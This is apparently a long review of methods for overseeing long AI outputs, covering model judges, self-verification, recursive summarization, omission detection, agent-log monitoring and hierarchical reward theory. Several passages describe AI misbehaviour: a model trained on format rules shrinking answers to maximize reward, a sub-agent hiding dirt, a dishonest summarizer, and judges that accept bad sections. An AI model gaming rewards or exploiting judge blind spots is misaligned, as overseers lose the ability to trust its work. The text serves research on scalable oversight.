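| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 | 22 | 0.444 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Passage only | 49 | 96 | 0.558 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 10 | 3 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Passage only | 33 | 6 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-8B | Passage only | 28 | 39 | 0.597 |

Macro-F1 combines accuracy on good and bad passages, weighting both groups equally. A judge that accepted everything would score 0.427 here, so Qwen2.5-32B barely distinguished good passages from bad when given whole documents. Qwen3-8B, given only the passage, outscored the much larger Gemma, which was given the whole document. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that judges of long documents mostly fail to find the relevant text.

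The comparison somewhat favours the short passages. The human annotators saw the same narrow extracts, so a judge could get no credit under their labels for noticing a problem elsewhere in the document. The two conditions also used different instructions. Even so, accepting 68 of 78 bad passages is a poor result, and a slight bias in the labels is unlikely to explain it.

Gemma did best when it had only the passage to read, but it still accepted 45 of the 78 bad passages, a miss rate of 58%. The earlier calculations for the water report assumed 1%. At 58%, a report with one flawed section would probably be approved, even if the judge examined every section. The rate for ordinary documents may differ, because the researchers chose the sample partly based on an earlier judge's verdicts. They tried several changes to the judge's instructions and the amount of surrounding text, but these moved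 the score by at most one point. They suggest training a judge for the job.

LIFT also has no decomposition check, so nobody tests whether meeting all the requirements would produce a useful document. Each requirement can pass even when two sections contradict each other.

Checks that ignore content are worse. Goldstein and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on IFTrain, an existing set of tasks whose rules test only wording and format. The model's reward reached the maximum while its median answer shrank from 114 words to 18. Some answers contained little beyond the required words. When they trained the same model on LIFT's tasks, where content requirements count, its median answer stayed above 380 words.

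### Rubric trees

A rubric tree applies the same idea to a whole project. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers worked with the papers' original authors to divide each reproduction into smaller and smaller requirements, until they had 8,316 in total that a judge could mark as met or not met. A typical one might concern a single function or experimental result. The best model judge they tested, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human graders.

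That is higher than Gemma's 0.73 on LIFT, but the tasks and samples differ too much for a direct comparison. The paper's own authors helped write the requirements, which gave the judge something specific to check. This preparation takes a lot of work, and the city would have to repeat it for every new type of report.

The tree combines its marks by weighted average, which suits a benchmark but not a decision to approve a report. If each of the water report's 100 sections counted equally, a report with one fatal error would score 99%. The reasoning from the sections to the recommendation works only if every claim holds, so an official should use the tree as a list of places to check and ignore the average.

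### VeriHarness: a model checks its own work

The strongest available model often writes the output, so there is no stronger model to check it. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model can achieve by checking its own work with tools. The test used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on five benchmarks of office and programming work, where the outputs include reports, spreadsheets and code changes. Each model attempted every task ten times, then checked its own attempts without access to the correct answers or the marking criteria.

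The verifier works in two separate contexts so that neither affects what the other looks at. In one, it finds claims the ten attempts disagree on and checks the source files to see which version is right. In the other, it looks for mistakes that all ten share and requirements that all ten missed. A fresh context receives both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it. In the researchers' example, two attempts report revenue of 100 million from a draft, while a third reports 120 million from the final accounts. The verifier settles this by checking the file history. All three attempts label the amount as dollars, and the verifier discovers that the accounts are in euros only when it looks for shared mistakes.

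On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, legal and consulting tasks, Opus's ten attempts often shared mistakes. They agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of those were wrong. They disagreed on another 775. At least one attempt had the right answer for 74% of the disputed claims, but the most common answer was right for only 47%.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
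| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Plain verifier with tools, choosing an attempt | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Plain verifier with tools, also correcting it | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness without written skills, also correcting | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness, also correcting it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

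The scores are averages across the five benchmarks, each marked on its own 100-point scale. VeriHarness gained 6.2 points over a single attempt with Flash and 6.4 with Opus. The "skills" in the table are 18 short guides, some with scripts, on what tends to go wrong in particular kinds of work. Without them, VeriHarness beat the plain verifier, a model with the same tools, by only 0.6 points with Flash and 0.7 with Opus, so most of its advantage over that verifier came from the guides. Some of the guides also describe how graders mark each type of work, which may explain part of the gain.

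Model judges did much of the grading, so the corrections may have raised the judges' scores without improving the outputs. The results on SpreadsheetBench 2 are some evidence against this. That benchmark recalculates each workbook and compares its cells with a reference copy, and VeriHarness still gained 4.9 points with Flash and 4.2 with Opus.

Choosing among attempts helped mainly where their answers differed. On APEX-Agents tasks, VeriHarness's choice scored 6.1 points above the average attempt where Opus's ten answers differed, and 0.6 points above it where all ten were the same. The search for shared mistakes never rejected a correct shared claim, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those, the verifier had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write its own guides from past failures, it learned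 on two benchmarks not to treat a matching recalculation as confirmation.

Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and correcting it cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of making the ten attempts. The project made roughly 26,000 attempts for over $100,000 in total, or nearly $40 for each set of ten. After choosing and correcting, Opus completed 47.5% of the APEX-Agents tasks, up from 35.8%.

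### Is a weak judge enough for short pieces?

LIFT supports the claim that judges do better with short passages, but it also shows that they can still accept most of the bad ones. The case for splitting relies on a stronger assumption, that a weak judge becomes reliable once the pieces are short enough.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested small models on questions that were already short. One model answers a question, and a second reads the answer while the researchers record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). They calculate the second model's perplexity, or surprise, as

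exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*. If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 0.01, its perplexity is 100, which suggests that the answer may be wrong.

The researchers measured how often the second model's surprise was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the average was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. The size of the ability gap between the two models made no detectable difference. Some of the best results came from models of the same size but from different families, probably because they had learned different things and made different mistakes. A second model's judgment can therefore help identify wrong answers, even though it ranks lowest on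 Yin's scale.

However, models of the same size can still differ in ability. In one of the most successful pairs, Qwen-7B scored 0.90 when checking OLMo-7B, but Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo only 56%.

A stronger verifier clearly helped on TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words. Pairs with a large gap in ability averaged 0.78, and pairs with a small gap averaged 0.59. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was about equally accurate, surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance. If the verifier lacks the same fact as the writer, the writer's mistake will not produce a high surprise score.

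The method of checking also mattered. When the researchers asked the second model directly whether an MMLU answer was correct, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. On school mathematics problems, surprise scored only 0.62, but having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers scored 0.90. That method works only if the second model can solve the problem itself, which a weak model often cannot.

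All these models had at most 8 billion parameters, and in every pair the verifier was at least as accurate as the writer. Gorbett and Jana did not test a verifier weaker than the writer, which is the official's situation with the water report. They expect the signal to weaken as the verifier loses its advantage.

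## Checking summaries of finished work

If the water report already exists, a model can summarize it for the official in stages, making the text ten times shorter at each stage. It first reduces each of the 100 sections from 600 words to 60, so 60,000 words become 6,000. It then reduces the ten section summaries in each chapter to one 60-word summary, which leaves 600 words for the whole report. One more stage would produce a single paragraph.

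The official can check each summary against the text directly below it. For each comparison, the official reads only 660 words at a time, 600 in the longer text and 60 in the summary. The 111 comparisons total 73,260 words, almost the same as a full check of a report written from an outline.

Each comparison tests a summary's accuracy (whether the text one level down supports everything in it) and its coverage (whether it keeps what matters). If every summary is accurate, the original text supports the final paragraph, by the same induction that applies to an outline. But omissions accumulate. If each step keeps 90% of the facts that belong in the final paragraph, only about 73% survive all three steps, even though each step looks good by itself.

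An accurate summary can also describe a report that is wrong. The official still has to judge the report's reasoning, and can do so only if the summary preserves any faults in that reasoning. A summary of the Bun translation might correctly mention that the new code sets a placeholder value, but a reader would not learn from this that the value was wrong.

### Summaries of whole novels

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels in this way. The company's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), presents the project as a test of ways to supervise work that is difficult or slow to evaluate.

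GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage, merged the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and then merged the results in groups of up to eight until one summary remained. This usually took three rounds of merging. At each step the model also saw as many of its earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so it could follow the story.

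Human labelers worked on the same short tasks. At first they wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they picked the better of two model summaries of the same input. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward for training the summarizer. Each summary was rewarded only for its own quality, so a bad passage summary was not penalized further for making the book summary worse.

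The labelers judged each summary only against its direct input. If a passage summary contained a mistake, a labeler at the next level had to treat it as part of the story. Wu and colleagues wanted to let labelers consult the original text, but their models could not process enough text to make this practical. Limiting labelers to the direct input saved a great deal of time. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one of the short tasks.

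The researchers ran the final test on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but their average was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the individual steps that produced them, so the ratings of the steps overstated the quality of the result. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors accumulating from level to level.

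The most common complaint was that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. It also missed the point of some books. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he wanted to marry her. The passage alone did not make clear that he meant a dance, so a labeler who saw only that passage would have had little reason to object.

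Other errors came from the model's memory. A summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the main trilogy. Reports may be easier than novels, since all six nonfiction books in the test were among the 11 highest rated.

### Putting the source back

Researchers can now prompt a model to summarize and merge without training it on labelers' choices, and some models can read several novels at once. Merging can still amplify errors, because each step uses only the summaries below it. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) therefore added passages from the original to the summaries at each merge. They tested two Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, all longer than 100,000 tokens.

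Merging with source passages beat plain merging on almost every measure. The version that most often ranked first supplemented the summaries with sentences extracted from the source. With the smaller model, two versions that replaced the summaries with source passages raised one faithfulness score for books by about 10 points. That score compares a summary with its source automatically, so it may favour wording taken from the source. Ou and Lapata found that the summaries were still needed for good coverage.

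The official could use source passages in the same way. Adding 600 words of quotations to the check of a chapter summary would bring it to 1,260 words, within the official's limit of 2,000. The quotations would help the official catch mistakes like the marriage proposal, provided that whoever selects them includes the relevant ones.

### Condensed chains of reasoning

A model's reasoning can also be too long to check comfortably. Before answering a hard problem, many models write a chain of thought, a long working-out full of dead ends and recalculations. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025; a different Wu from the one in the book project) uses another model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite this chain as a direct solution of about seven steps before verifying it. The verifier, also called OPV, reads the solution and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. It looks for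 the first error because later steps may depend on it.

OPV began as an existing model with 32 billion parameters. In each round of training, it judged each solution several times, and the researchers mainly sent experts the solutions on which its verdicts varied most. About a fifth of the sample came from solutions it judged consistently, in case those verdicts were wrong. Three experts marked each solution independently. A label counted only if all three found the solution correct, or if at least two placed an error within the same two-step window. The researchers collected more than 40,000 annotated solutions.

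The verifier then trained on successful checks, both its own and other models', and by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of −1 if it called a correct solution wrong or a wrong one correct. If it rightly reported an error, it received λ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of steps between the error's reported location and the one the experts chose, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5, for example, an exact answer would earn 1 and an answer two steps away 0.25.

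The table gives F1 scores for judging, without a reference answer, whether a solution contains any error. OPV-Bench is the researchers' own set of 2,202 solutions, and ProcessBench is an older public benchmark.

| Verifier | OPV-Bench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| OPV | 83.1 | 93.8 |
| The same model before training | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 76.3 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 73.6 | 94.1 |
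| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 94.2 |

Neither benchmark compares OPV with a verifier that reads the whole chain. On OPV-Bench, all the models judged the same condensed solutions. ProcessBench uses answers from models that do not write long chains of thought. OPV's gain of 7.6 points over its starting model therefore measures the effect of training, and OPV had the advantage of training on labels from experts who followed the same rules as those who labeled the test. Condensing probably helped indirectly by making solutions short enough for experts to annotate tens of thousands of them.

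The quality of the summary matters. The researchers first tried the summaries that models normally write after their reasoning, but these omitted crucial steps, and better instructions did not fix the problem, so they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the solutions instead. To save money, they went back to the ordinary summaries when they used OPV to screen 674,000 mathematical entries in a training dataset. OPV flagged 53,700 entries. Experts examined 50 of these and agreed that 44 had a problem. Two of the other six were correct solutions whose summaries had introduced a logical gap.

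A missing step in a proof is often noticeable because each step has to follow from earlier ones. A summarizer could also repair a faulty step, and the verifier could then approve an argument that the original chain did not contain. DeepSeek-V3's instructions were to leave no logical gaps and add nothing new, but it could not do both if the original had a gap. The 50 expert checks could not reveal such repairs because they covered only solutions that OPV had flagged.

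### Facts that drop out

Sentences in a report do not have to follow from one another like the steps of a proof, so a fact can be missing without leaving a gap. Suppose section 4.2 of the water report estimates construction at $150 million but adds that a state rule may require the city to dig up the old pipes, which would cost another $70 million. The section summary includes the $150 million but omits the rule. The chapter summary agrees with the section summaries, and the final paragraph agrees with the chapter summaries, so every check above the section level passes despite the omission.

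If the summary instead stated that the city may leave the old pipes in the ground, an official who doubted this could trace it down to section 4.2 by reading about 1,800 words. But when the summary omits the rule, the official has no statement to doubt. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) identifies this as the reason omissions are hard to verify. An official can check a few suspicious statements by following a few paths, but must compare every section with its summary to make sure nothing important is missing.

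Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from hospitals, where models now summarize patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 such summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations (statements the record does not support). The difference was smaller in another evaluation it cites, where 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

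### Searching the source for omissions

Lin and colleagues built a detector that finds important information missing from AI summaries of patients' notes. It learned from past hospital stays which sentences in the notes doctors tend to include in their own summaries. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes by importance. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers each of the top 100, and the detector lists the ones left out.

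Two doctors reviewed the ten sentences that a trained detector ranked as the most likely omissions from each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, an average of 5.64 per summary, and both confirmed 71. When a language model ranked the sentences instead, at least one doctor confirmed 83 and both confirmed 17. Screening a summary with the detector cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

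These counts do not show how many omissions the detector missed. To find out, doctors would have had to read the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences each. In a separate test, the top 100 sentences included about 52% of those a model had labeled important, and the model's labels agreed only moderately with doctors' labels. The doctors also reviewed no harmless decoys, so nobody knows how readily they would have called one an omission. A city would have a more basic problem, since it is unlikely to have thousands of past reports with staff-written summaries to learn from.

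Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source and measure how probable the existing summary is given the altered version. If the $70 million in section 4.2 were changed to $20 million, a summary that mentioned the cost should become much less probable, while one that omitted it should hardly be affected. Someone still has to choose which fact to test. The researchers name semantic invariance as the main remaining problem, since the measure should respond to a change in meaning but not to a change in wording alone.

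Questions can also test how much a summary covers. In the book project, Wu and colleagues checked whether their model's final summaries contained the answers to 100 questions about books and film scripts. They found 10 correct answers and another 12 that were partly correct or that a reader could infer. When the model had the question in front of it at every stage of condensing, they found 29 correct answers and 8 of the weaker kind. The true rates were probably higher, because many questions in the dataset seemed to belong to a different text. The improvement suggests that an official should supply the important questions before a model condenses the report, though this takes a lot of computation if the model has to condense everything again for each question.

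A model could also write questions from each section, and another could try to answer them using only the summary. The questions must come from the source or from the city's needs, because someone who has read only the summary will not think to ask about the state rule. The answering model must not already know the text. The largest version of GPT-3 scored extremely well on the same set of questions without any summary, probably because it had learned about the books in training.

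A second, independent summary may include a fact that the first leaves out. In the book project, moving the boundaries between passages changed the summaries significantly, so a different summary is easy to produce. If two summaries each independently omit a given fact 20% of the time, both omit it 4% of the time. If the same model wrote both and tends to leave out the same kinds of facts, both could omit it nearly 20% of the time.

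### Logs of AI agents

An agent that works for hours leaves a log that few people will read in full. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system in which one model shortens overlong entries in such a log before other models look for faults. The first model handles the agent's thoughts, its actions and their results separately, and is meant to compress only what is redundant or wordy. The faults the system can find therefore depend on which details the first model keeps.

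Other tools let readers trace a summary back to the original log entries. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) group log entries into behaviours and link each behaviour to its evidence. They tested the method on software tasks in which a monitor must pick out the decisions that a user should verify, and report that it improved the search for evidence on both short and long inputs. The links make a description easy to check, and software could list the entries that no description cites.

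*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) displays a research agent's run as a tree that includes the directions the agent postponed or ruled out, with its reasons. OPV's summaries leave out such dead ends, which is sensible if the reader only wants to know whether the final solution is correct. But a supervisor may care most about a dead end, for example if the agent tried and failed to open a file it had no permission to read.

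### Random paths

The official can also choose a few sections at random, read them in full and note what a fair summary of each should have kept. The official then follows those facts up through the section, chapter and report summaries to see where any are dropped. This check does not depend on a model's view of what is important, and a dishonest summarizer cannot know in advance which sections to treat honestly. The number of sections needed depends on how common the omissions are.

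Random paths work poorly when the important information is spread over many sections. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds gradually through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. In the water report, thirty sections might each contain an assumption that slightly favours replacing the pipes. Each assumption could be defensible and too small to belong in a 60-word summary, even if together they decided the recommendation.

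## Training a model when feedback covers only short pieces

The official's verdicts can also help train the model that writes the reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training gradually adjusts the model so that its attempts score higher. This can take hundreds of thousands of attempts, so nobody can read a 60,000-word report to set each reward. The official could reward single sections or outlines instead, but a model that learns to write good sections may still produce a bad report.

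### Proposals from 2016 and 2018

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses this problem using the example of a robot that cleans offices. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but no user will spend hours inspecting it after every training attempt. One suggestion in the paper is hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent chooses a few broad tasks, such as cleaning the kitchen, and assigns each to a sub-agent, which it rewards for completing the task. Sub-agents can delegate parts of their tasks in the same way. The person rewards only the top-level agent, and can do so rarely, because the sub-agents receive frequent rewards from the agents above them.

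In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues warn that sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals. For example, a sub-agent rewarded for leaving no visible dirt in a kitchen could learn to hide the dirt, and the top-level agent would then plan the rest of the day as if the kitchen were clean.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes training an agent with rewards from a model that has learned to predict a person's judgements, as in OpenAI's later book project. In the recursive version, agents that have already learned narrow tasks help the person judge the next agent's work. For instance, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels could use helpers for tasks that are easier than writing a novel, such as summarizing the plot, checking the spelling and describing how the characters develop.

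The paper also proposes feedback at several levels, with spelling and tone judged paragraph by paragraph and plot judged over the whole book. It also suggests a process similar to approving an outline, in which one part of the system writes a readable plan, the user can review it, and another part carries it out.

Leike and colleagues point out that the evaluation has to cover everything that matters, because training can push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment with format rules, for example, the rules did not cover content, and the answers shrank to almost nothing. Leike and colleagues left open whether one helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. If each of ten agents in a series added one mistake, there would be ten in total, but if each agent after the first doubled the mistakes it inherited, a single mistake would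 become 512. They argued that if the errors stay bounded, an induction could show that every agent in the series is aligned with the user's intentions.

### A chapter as a decision problem

Yan and Lipton prove that errors add up rather than multiply in one formal setting with two levels. They treat writing as a Markov decision process. At each step of this process, the writer is in some state, takes an action, earns a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and action. For an essay, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a language model is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards.

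A high-level policy sets *H*ₕ goals in turn, and a low-level policy takes up to *H*ₗ steps to meet each one, so the full output can have *H*ₕ × *H*ₗ steps. In chapter 4 of the water report, the high-level policy sets ten goals, one for each section, such as adding a section on the cost of road closures. The low-level policy writes up to 600 words per section, and each word is a step, so the chapter can have 6,000 steps. A person can give reliable feedback on at most max(*H*ₕ, *H*ₗ) steps, or 600 in this case. That is enough for the list of ten goals or for one section, but not for the whole chapter.

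A goal function *g* turns each goal into a target. If the text so far is *s* and the high-level policy chooses action *a*, the section should end in the state *g*(*s*, *a*). Writing one section is therefore a small decision problem with a starting point, a target and 600 steps.

The two levels are hard to train together because the quality of the sections keeps changing. Early in training, the model may write so badly about groundwater that the best outline avoids the subject. A few weeks later it may write about it well, so the high-level policy has to plan the outline by estimating how well each section will be written.

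### The reward for reaching the goal

If the reward for a section depends only on that section's quality, its writer gains nothing by preparing the ground for later sections. A lively section on road closures could earn full marks without ever stating the $60 million that the chapter total needs. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for ending in the goal state. The reward at step *h* of a section is

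*r*(*s*′, *a*′) + κ · 1[*h* = *H*ₗ and *s*′ = *g*(*s*, *a*)],

where *r*(*s*′, *a*′) is the ordinary reward for that step. The expression in square brackets contributes 1 if the section has ended in its goal state and 0 otherwise. The weight κ is max(*C*, 2*H*ₕ*H*ₗ), where *C* is a constant large enough that the best-scoring policy for each section always reaches its goal.

For chapter 4, κ is at least 2*H*ₕ*H*ₗ = 2 × 10 × 600 = 12,000. A section can earn at most 600 for its own quality, and the whole chapter at most 6,000. Reaching the goal is therefore worth at least 20 times as much as the best possible prose in a section.

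The factor of 2 comes from the proof. When a section misses its goal, the rest of the chapter may be worth less than it would have been, and the learning algorithm may also have overestimated what the rest was worth. Each of these losses is at most 6,000, so a weight of 12,000 covers both.

Suppose a livelier draft would raise a section's own return by 300 but might miss the goal. With a weight of 12,000, the risk is worth taking only if the chance of missing is below 2.5%, which limits the expected damage to the rest of the chapter to 150, half of what the section gains. With a weight of 500, the section's writer would accept a chance of up to 60%, and the expected damage could reach 3,600. The large weight prevents the writer from improving the section's score at the chapter's expense.

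### Ratings and comparisons

Yan and Lipton first consider numerical ratings. Their algorithm estimates how well the model can write each kind of section, adding a bonus for kinds the model has rarely tried to avoid dropping them too early. It then chooses the goals with the highest estimated total. While planning, it assumes that every section will reach its goal, which keeps the high-level policy's problem stable while the sections are still improving. Nobody has to rate the outline, because the chapter's return is the sum of its sections' returns.

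The main result bounds regret, which is the model's total shortfall from the best possible return over all its attempts. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for chance variation, the regret of the whole is at most the sum of the regrets of the subtasks. If each of ten sections falls short by 30 points, the chapter falls short by at most roughly 300 out of 6,000. The model can reuse what it learns across sections that pose the same problem, such as estimating pipe costs in two similar districts. With a standard learning algorithm for the sections, the average shortfall per attempt halves when the number of attempts quadruples.

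This answers Leike and colleagues' question favourably for this setting, but a section's regret includes κ whenever the section misses its goal. A 1% chance of missing adds 120 points to a section's expected regret. Ten such sections add 1,200 points, a fifth of the chapter's maximum score. The guarantee is therefore useful only if sections almost always reach their goals.

People are often poor at giving numerical rewards, as Leike and colleagues note, so many training methods ask which of two drafts is better. The usual model of such choices, which Yan and Lipton adopt, gives the probability of preferring draft 1 as

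σ(*q*₁ − *q*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the true values of the drafts. Two equal drafts each win half the time. A draft that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 wins 95% of the time.

Comparing drafts of individual sections may not provide enough feedback. Suppose any section on loan interest is worth an extra 500 points because the recommendation depends on it, while a section on the history of the waterworks is worth nothing extra. When the official compares two drafts about interest, both get the extra 500 points, so the bonus cancels out. The comparisons would have the same results if the history section were the valuable one. Yan and Lipton use a pair of cases like this to prove that any deterministic learning algorithm will choose the wrong goal on some problems, however many section comparisons it receives. In such cases, someone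 has to compare outlines too.

Section comparisons are enough if the qualities that make one topic more valuable than another also vary between drafts on the same topic. For example, if only accuracy and clarity matter, comparing drafts on road closures shows how much each quality is worth, and the model can apply this to other topics. Yan and Lipton advise against collecting outline comparisons in such cases, because section comparisons alone give equal or better rates.

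Both kinds of comparison fit within the official's 2,000-word limit. Two drafts of a section come to 1,200 words, and so do two lists of ten 60-word claims.

### Judging an outline as it stands or as it could be

When comparing two outlines, the official has to imagine the finished text. The official can judge how good each chapter would be if the model wrote the sections as well as it currently can, which Yan and Lipton call current feedback. Alternatively, the official can judge how good each chapter would be if every section were perfect, which they call idealized feedback. An official who approves an outline before the model has written anything is usually giving idealized feedback. A decomposition check has the same form, since it assesses what would follow if the section claims were true.

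To give current feedback, the official must keep track of how well the model writes each kind of section throughout training. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance could supply this information but leave the method for future work. Idealized feedback requires less of the official but can favour an outline that the model cannot carry out. For example, a chapter based on a detailed groundwater model may seem the best choice, even if the AI would fill it with mistakes.

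Collecting more outline comparisons does not remove this bias, because every new comparison can contain it. In Yan and Lipton's bound, the squared bias summed over *N*ₕ outline comparisons is proportional to *N*ₕ/*N*ₗ, where *N*ₗ is the number of section comparisons. The bias in each comparison shrinks only as the sections get better.

| Feedback used | How the bound on the shortfall falls | Section comparisons needed to halve the section term |
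|---|---|---|
| Sections only, where that is enough | 1/√*N*ₗ | 4 times as many |
| Sections, and outlines as currently executed | 1/√*N*ₗ + 1/√*N*ₕ | 4 times as many |
| Sections, and outlines as if perfectly executed | 1/∜*N*ₗ + 1/√*N*ₕ | 16 times as many |

Halving the section term takes four times as many section comparisons with current feedback, where the term falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, and 16 times as many with idealized feedback, where it falls with the fourth root. If the official has already made 1,000 section comparisons at 1,200 words each, they have read 1.2 million words. Halving the term would bring that total to 4.8 million words with current feedback and 19.2 million with idealized feedback. The rates are upper bounds that leave out constants, so idealized feedback may do better than this in practice. Halving the outline term takes four times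 as many outline comparisons with either kind of feedback.

### What the theorems assume

The standard example in hierarchical reinforcement learning is a maze, where a high-level policy picks a door and a low-level policy walks to it. The door exists, anyone can see whether the low-level policy has reached it, and the next room is the same whichever route it took. Writing a report differs from walking through a maze in all three respects.

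Yan and Lipton assume that for every goal there is some policy that reaches it with certainty. This assumption fails for the goal "show that replacement is cheaper" if repair is actually cheaper. A bonus of 12,000 would then put enormous pressure on the model to make a false claim look established. The official can reduce this pressure by setting goals that a section can always reach honestly, such as "compare the cost of replacement with the cost of repair".

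The training process must also check whether a section has reached its goal, which in a report requires checking the content. Suppose the judge were Gemma-4-31B, reading only the relevant passage, with the error rates that Goldstein and colleagues measured. A section would have a 97% chance of earning the bonus if it reached its goal and a 58% chance if it did not, so a weight of 12,000 would have the effect of about 4,800, less than the 6,000 that the rest of the chapter could lose from a missed goal. If the judge's errors were random, a weight of about 30,000 would make up for them. But if the judge always accepts a certain kind of bad section, perhaps one with tidy headings and a confident tone, no weight will train the model to avoid writing it.

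The limit on feedback restricts how many steps a person has to judge, but not the size of the state in which those steps begin. To rate the tenth section for consistency with the rest of the chapter, the official would need to know what the first nine sections say, which is 5,400 words of text. A short summary could replace those sections, but only if it included every assumption that the tenth might contradict.

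Someone must also supply a good goal function in advance. Yan and Lipton defend this assumption by noting that people already know how to divide essays into arguments and books into chapters. They acknowledge that the goals limit how good the trained model can be. If none of the ten goals for chapter 4 includes interest, the model can have zero regret and still reach the wrong total, because regret compares it with the best policy under the same goals. They suggest starting with several goal functions and letting an algorithm learn which one earns the highest return. This would help if at least one function included interest and the ratings reflected the importance of interest.

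Their proofs also assume that ratings vary at random around the true value and that comparisons follow the formula above. An official who consistently prefers longer drafts violates both assumptions. For comparisons, Yan and Lipton also assume that instructions can make labelers give the goal enough weight. With a weight of 12,000, the formula implies that a labeler will almost never prefer a draft that misses the goal to one that reaches it, and few people are that reliable.

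The results describe how errors shrink as feedback grows, but they are little help in estimating how much feedback a city would need. One constant in the bound for idealized feedback grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights, so a weight of 12,000 makes it extremely large. For numerical ratings with the standard section algorithm, the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states a section can pass through. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible sections of 600 words. Yan and Lipton ran no experiments that could show how much better real training does than these bounds suggest.

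### Two levels of reward on short answers

Other researchers have trained models on rewards at more than one level, though not in the way the theory describes. In *ALaRM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. One reward model scored the whole answer. Another checked each sentence for incorrect or unsupported facts, and classified about 78% of sentences correctly in a separate test.

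If an answer's overall score was below a threshold, training used only that score. Otherwise, training added the sentence scores, which the researchers converted to positive numbers so that passing the threshold always increased the reward. The model therefore had to write a generally good answer before its factual details could add to the reward. About 30% of its initial answers passed the threshold. The researchers chose factuality as the detailed reward because it agreed with the overall score more often than relevance, completeness or length did.

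GPT-3.5 then compared answers from models trained in different ways. The two-level version won 59% of decided comparisons against training on the overall score alone, 54% against training on a simple sum of the two rewards, and 49% against training on factuality alone. The result against the simple sum varied by about 6 percentage points across three training runs, so it is weak evidence that the threshold itself helped.

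The experiment also provides little evidence about long outputs. Lai and colleagues call the task long-form question answering, but the two-level model's answers averaged 98 tokens, which is shorter than two of the section claims in the water report and short enough for any judge to read in full.

### Checklists for longer texts

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-RL*, trained models on much longer writing. They collected 32,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots, with an average target length of 2,269 words. A large model turned each request into a checklist, averaging 5.5 items, of what the user had asked for and would probably expect. For a request to plan a set of storage disks, one item was whether the design used the two smallest disks to start the computer.

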